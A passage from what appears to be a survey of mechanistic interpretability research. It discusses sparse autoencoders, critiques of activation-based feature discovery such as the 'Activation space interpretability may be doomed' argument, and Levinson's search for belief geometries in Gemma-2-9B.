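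Sparse autoencoders preserve the circle, but they spread it over many directions that an analyst has to put back together. Engels and colleagues did this by grouping similar directions. Bhalla and colleagues found that similarity was a poor guide for colours, weekdays and temperatures, and that grouping directions by how often they are active together worked better. They regard this as a workaround too, because the groups can only be as good as the directions.

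### Features of the activations and features of the model

Other critics object to the assumed form. *Diverse Dictionary Learning* (2026) points out that sparse autoencoders assume activations depend linearly on the underlying concepts, and that the pressure towards sparsity can split one concept into several or absorb it into another. The paper proposes its own method as the remedy. Researchers also often assume that a model with enough dimensions would store all concepts at right angles. In the networks Shai and colleagues studied in their work on factored representations, the points within each subspace were not at right angles, because contexts that lead to similar predictions lie close together.

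*Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats splitting a network into parts as the first step of reverse engineering, so a mistake there affects every later step. The most basic objection is to methods that look only at activations. *Activation space interpretability may be doomed* (Lucius Bushnaq and co-authors, Apollo Research) argues that these methods probably find features of the activations, which describe how the data are distributed, instead of features of the model, which its computations use. For example, given red and blue squares and circles, an autoencoder could learn four directions, one for each combination, or two for colour and two for shape. The combinations are sparser because each input activates only one direction instead of two. But if three features were active in each of two groups, the combinations would need nine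 active directions and the separate features only six. Which description is sparser therefore depends on the data, and sparsity doesn't show which features the later layers read.

In the discussion under *Activation space interpretability may be doomed*, readers replied that an analyst can check a feature by changing it and observing the output. Some also thought it useful to know that a model represents "red" and "square", even if it combines them differently. The authors answered that individual neurons describe the activations just as completely, and that the whole purpose of splitting up a model's activations is to work out its own features from what it does next. They said "may" in the title because they accepted that their argument is not conclusive.

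The objection also applies to theory-derived bases when the theory is about the data. GPT-2 represents the months in a circle that it can't use to answer questions, and a correct theory of word counts would still predict that circle. The objection is slightly weaker for theories of the task, because they describe something the network has to compute. But researchers still needed ablations to show that the addition network uses its waves.

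*Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (Levinson, 2026) combined the two approaches, taking the shape from theory and the directions from data. Levinson trained sparse autoencoders on the language model Gemma-2-9B, grouped their directions and looked for groups whose activations filled a triangle or its higher-dimensional equivalent, as beliefs about a few hidden states would. The method had worked on a small transformer trained on a known process, and in Gemma it produced 13 main candidates. Because tiling can create such shapes by accident, Levinson also tested whether position within the shape predicted more than any single direction did. It clearly did for three candidates near the shape's corners and for four in its interior. Levinson calls this preliminary evidence, and nobody knows what the hidden states would be.
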